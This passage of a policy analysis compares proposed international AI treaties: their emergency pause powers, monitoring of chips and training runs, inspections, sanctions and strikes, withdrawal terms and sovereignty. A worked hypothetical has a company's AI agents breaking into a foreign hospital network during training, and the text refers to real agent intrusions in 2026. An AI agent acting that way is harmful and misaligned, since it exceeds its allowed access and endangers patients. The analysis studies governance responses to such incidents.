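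| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Miotti | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^24 operations, or signs of danger in a smaller monitored run | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a size threshold | Developing or using a system above 10^24 operations | A country's oversight falls short of international standards |
| Who decides | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | A network of safety institutes, with no voting rule | Each state, until the parties create an agency | The International AI Organization |
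| Who must act | States | States | States | States, which license companies |
| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors and national intelligence | Audits, reports from cloud companies and possible inspections | States' own reports, with inspections to be negotiated | Certification of each country |
| Penalty | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack | None specified | None, but states report suspects to the UN Security Council | Import bans |
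| Way out | 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters | None specified | Six months' notice | Presumably, giving up certification |

The compute thresholds in these proposals are partly guesswork. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaties that would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

### The emergency clauses

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives emergency powers to a technical body run by a director-general. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees the body. Under Article III, the director-general may tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research "immediately in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts 30 days and needs the approval of both Council members to continue. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions,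 but the draft is unclear about whether this veto applies during the first 30 days.

Under Article IV, if monitoring of an approved training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The pause has no expiry date, and the body has no deadline for deciding whether to order one.

Article IV of Miotti's proposed treaty leaves emergencies to national governments. Each state must prepare and regularly test a plan to "swiftly detect and halt dangerous artificial intelligence development", and no outsider can activate it. Examples of such measures include stopping a training run and withdrawing customers' access to a released model.

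The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no emergency clause. Its summary describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations require the states themselves to carry out any pause. Trager and colleagues propose certifying a country's whole system of oversight, which is poorly suited to stopping a single model quickly.

Miotti's text is the only one of the three treaty proposals that expressly provides for withdrawing a released model, and it gives that decision to states. Scher and colleagues deliberately let people keep running existing models, because policing their use would need more intrusive monitoring. They judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, so a new version of their treaty would probably need a power over models in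 use. The nearest substitute in the current draft is to shut off chips when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing.

### Finding hidden training runs

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to track than software. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

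Larger hidden clusters are the weak point because a government could finish a banned training run in one that its rivals might never find. If 16 chips need two years for a banned run, 1,000 chips working equally efficiently need about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100.

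Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. To compensate for the possible veto, the MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers and on the two powers spying on each other.

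Scholefield and colleagues rely more on audits. Safety institutes would examine models from the inside at set points during development, while cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. However, an institute may get that level of access only to models from its own country. Other institutes would then have to trust its results, which is difficult when that institute's government wants the model to succeed.

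### Punishing a state that refuses

If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand tighter monitoring or the surrender of chips, and it can call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus, so the Council could not punish either founding member against its will.

Article XII allows individual states to act without the Council. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. The party should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets the article's conditions.

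The legal basis for strikes is weak. The article invokes the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not one. States also disagree about whether they may strike before an attack. A party to the treaty might be able to consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, but a state outside the treaty has not consented, and the Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

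Attacking a data center in the United States or China could also start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues accept military action as a last resort because they consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A government that does not share that view has little reason to promise to tolerate such attacks.

### Easy exits and durable treaties

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how limits on AI development should end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none defines the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit provisions mainly cover withdrawal by a single state, with notice periods ranging from three months under the Biological Weapons Convention to two years under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

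Governments will join a treaty more readily if they have a right to leave, because their views of AI could change within a year or two. Finke adds that a state without an acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules.

If members can withdraw from a treaty, the others cannot count on it lasting. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An AI treaty could collapse faster, because if one major developer resumed unrestricted training, the others would be under pressure to follow.

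Finke recommends a five-year agreement that parties could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. During those years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that parties could respond in time if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

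Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, and in that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It also remains subject to Protective Actions. These terms would deter a state from leaving to resume large-scale training, but also from joining in the first place. The United States, for example, would be joining a treaty it could not leave with its AI industry intact.

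The conflict is much milder for a treaty limited to emergency orders, which could offer an easy exit without losing much force. A pause on training must last for years to achieve its purpose, while an emergency order may need to last only a few weeks. If a government gave notice on the day it received a 30-day order, even Finke's four-month notice period would keep it bound until the order had expired.

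### One escape under two treaties

Suppose an American company is training a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, which is within the MIRI draft's limit but above the threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. During the run, its agents enter a hospital network in a smaller country that belongs to the treaty but has no safety institute. The deadlines in the table come from the MIRI draft, and the times at which people notice, report and decide are assumptions.

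| Clock | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The agents enter the hospital network. | The agents enter the hospital network. |
| Hour 3 | The company notices, and so does the technical body, which is monitoring the run. | The company notices. The proposed treaty terms set no deadline for telling anyone. |
| Hour 9 | The technical body orders a pause. The United States does not use its veto, and the run stops. | The company chooses to inform the American institute. |
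| Hour 24 | The hospital's government complains to Washington. | The institutes start comparing evidence. |
| Hour 60 | Washington's 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint run out. | The institutes find the risk unacceptable. Washington must now ensure a pause. |
| Day 6 | Washington's five days to explain what happened run out. | The run stops if US law lets an official order it. |
| Day 30 | Any emergency tightening of the worldwide limits lapses unless both powers approve it. | The pause has no set end. |

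The MIRI draft is faster because monitors are in place before anything goes wrong. But if the United States had used its veto at hour 9, the run would have continued, and the smaller country would have had only a right to an explanation. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no formal veto, but a US government that disagreed with the institutes could fail to act, and the proposal specifies no penalty for that.

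The result would differ for a French company. France would have no seat on the original Executive Council, so the technical body could pause the run unless the United States or China objected. In either case, neither proposal expressly provides for withdrawing an earlier version of the model that has the same flaw and that the company is already selling.

### Who would give up control

The United States and China would lose the most from a halt in frontier development, and in return the MIRI draft gives them nearly all the power. Other parties would have to declare their chips, admit inspectors and get American and Chinese approval for their larger training runs, but they would have no vote. The two countries could together amend the agreement for everyone, without the other parties' consent. By contrast, a member of the World Health Organization can reject changes to its health regulations.

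Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic and quick, because fewer governments have to agree to each change. The United States and China would probably not consider any other kind of body with power over AI training. For other countries, joining would be closer to submission than to shared sovereignty. It would also not be entirely voluntary, because countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members.

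Supporters of an international body can reply that countries without AI developers have little control to lose, and that a treaty might at least give them warnings and a chance to be heard. This is a good argument for a body in which these countries can vote, but a poor one for the MIRI draft, which would let them join the Council's discussions only by invitation. It also does not apply to France or Canada, whose own AI companies would come under foreign orders.

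The United States and China, the two leading powers, both have reasons to refuse any such body. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home. They say China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. But American law cannot stop a model that runs in China, so the United States would gain something from a body that could halt development in both countries.

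China's objection is also weaker for an order to withdraw a model than for a training ban. Inspectors need access to chips and code to confirm that no secret training is going on, whereas anyone can check that a public model is offline by trying to use it. Outsiders could not see whether the company still used the model internally, but a treaty could start with public services, which would require much less inspection.

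Sovereignty does not give a state an unlimited right to let people use its territory to harm other countries. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government arguably already has a duty to act if it knows that an AI system on its territory is hacking foreign hospitals and it can stop the attacks. A treaty that let an international body order a short halt in such a case would mostly add a decision-maker and a deadline to that duty.

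A general power over training is harder to justify on these grounds, because it restricts a state before its companies have harmed anyone. Scher and colleagues answer that waiting for harm would be too late with superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. If governments believed the risk was that high, the loss of sovereignty would be minor by comparison. Finke also expects states to care less about sovereignty the more they fear AI. The case for a general power therefore depends mainly on the size of the risk, on which experts still disagree widely. The case for brief orders to stop harm already in progress does not depend on resolving that disagreement.

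### Abuse and capture

A country can benefit from halting a competitor's work even when there is no danger. The MIRI draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10^22 operations, and either can withhold it without giving a reason. China could use this to hold up American training runs, the United States could retaliate, and both could hold up everyone else's.

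Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. Developers would have to give the technical body all the code and data for a monitored run, and the technical body would have to share everything it received with the US and Chinese governments. Inspectors would not be allowed to take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. A French or Korean company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach its largest competitors.

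Governments could also misuse the same tools against their own citizens. The draft provides for interviews with AI researchers and tracking of their employment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison supports choosing an agreement over an unrestricted race, but not choosing this agreement over a narrower one that would need less surveillance.

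Safety institutes rely on developers for access and often for expertise, so they could come to see risks as the companies do. Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to carry out the most sensitive model tests, partly because developers have a conflict of interest. But a public institute still answers to a government that may want its own country's companies to win.

### Military systems and published weights

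Miotti's treaty covers military and civilian AI equally, and Scholefield and colleagues say theirs ideally would too. Trager and colleagues limit theirs to civilian AI. An exemption for the armed forces would make a treaty easier to sign, but it would also let a government keep a dangerous project outside the treaty's rules by moving it to the defense ministry. The MIRI draft has no exemption but allows automated monitoring to replace some physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider this unfair.

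No treaty can recall a model whose weights are public. Miotti's text bans even possessing a system trained with more than 10^24 operations, so states would have to pursue anyone with a copy of a large open-weight model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that threshold in mid-2025 and accepted that people would keep using those already released. They would ban further training of older models beyond 10^23 operations. That could prevent major improvements, but not harmful use of unmodified models or changes that take little compute and remove safeguards.

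An emergency power therefore has to work before developers publish the weights. A treaty could require developers to notify an international body weeks before releasing the weights of a frontier model, and allow a short delay if testers found a serious danger. Most of that burden would fall on China, whose companies publish many such models, while orders against hosted models would mostly burden the United States.

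### Texts prepared for the next crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis, so governments should have treaty texts ready. States would agree in advance on the main duties, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle violations. Separate modules would let them adapt the text to the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", such as AI help with designing biological weapons, that would trigger particular responses.

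The model for drafting these treaties in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. A US-led draft had been ready for years when governments agreed to the amendment. Existing IAEA guidelines helped in the same way after Chernobyl. But a prepared text does not bind anyone by itself, and the Kigali Amendment took effect only in 2019.

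Wilkinson and colleagues would also postpone the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. That makes drafting easier but leaves the main dispute to be settled during an emergency. It would be better to settle beforehand who may order a halt, for how long and on what evidence, even if no government signs yet.

A crisis may not produce agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 that reform is most likely when harm is undeniable, affects all major powers equally and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. The agent intrusions of summer 2026 did limited harm and came from American companies, so by these criteria it is unsurprising that they led to declarations rather than a treaty.

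Governments could set up a rapid response network of safety institutes without a treaty. Its members would exchange technical data within 24 to 48 hours of a serious incident. The network could build on existing cooperation, since the American and British institutes have tested models together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also describes an international network of institutes that the United States helped to create. But the report recommends a system centered on the UN, so China might be reluctant to rely on a network with American origins.

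In the Hugging Face case, a 48-hour rule would have given every institute the victim's evidence by 18 July, but this would have helped only if one of them had the power to question OpenAI. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give institutes formal crisis powers.

One could also argue that existing law is enough. If someone used AI to create a new pathogen, the International Health Regulations would already require governments to report the outbreak, whatever its cause. After a disaster, states can ask each other for help, and the Tampere Convention of 1998 makes it easier to bring in emergency communications equipment. A new AI treaty that duplicated these systems would waste time in a crisis.

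However, these laws deal with the effects of a disaster, and most focus on the country where people are being harmed. They would help that country treat patients or restore its phone network, but they give nobody the right to question a developer abroad or make it switch off the model. An AI agent could therefore keep attacking hospitals while the aid arrived.
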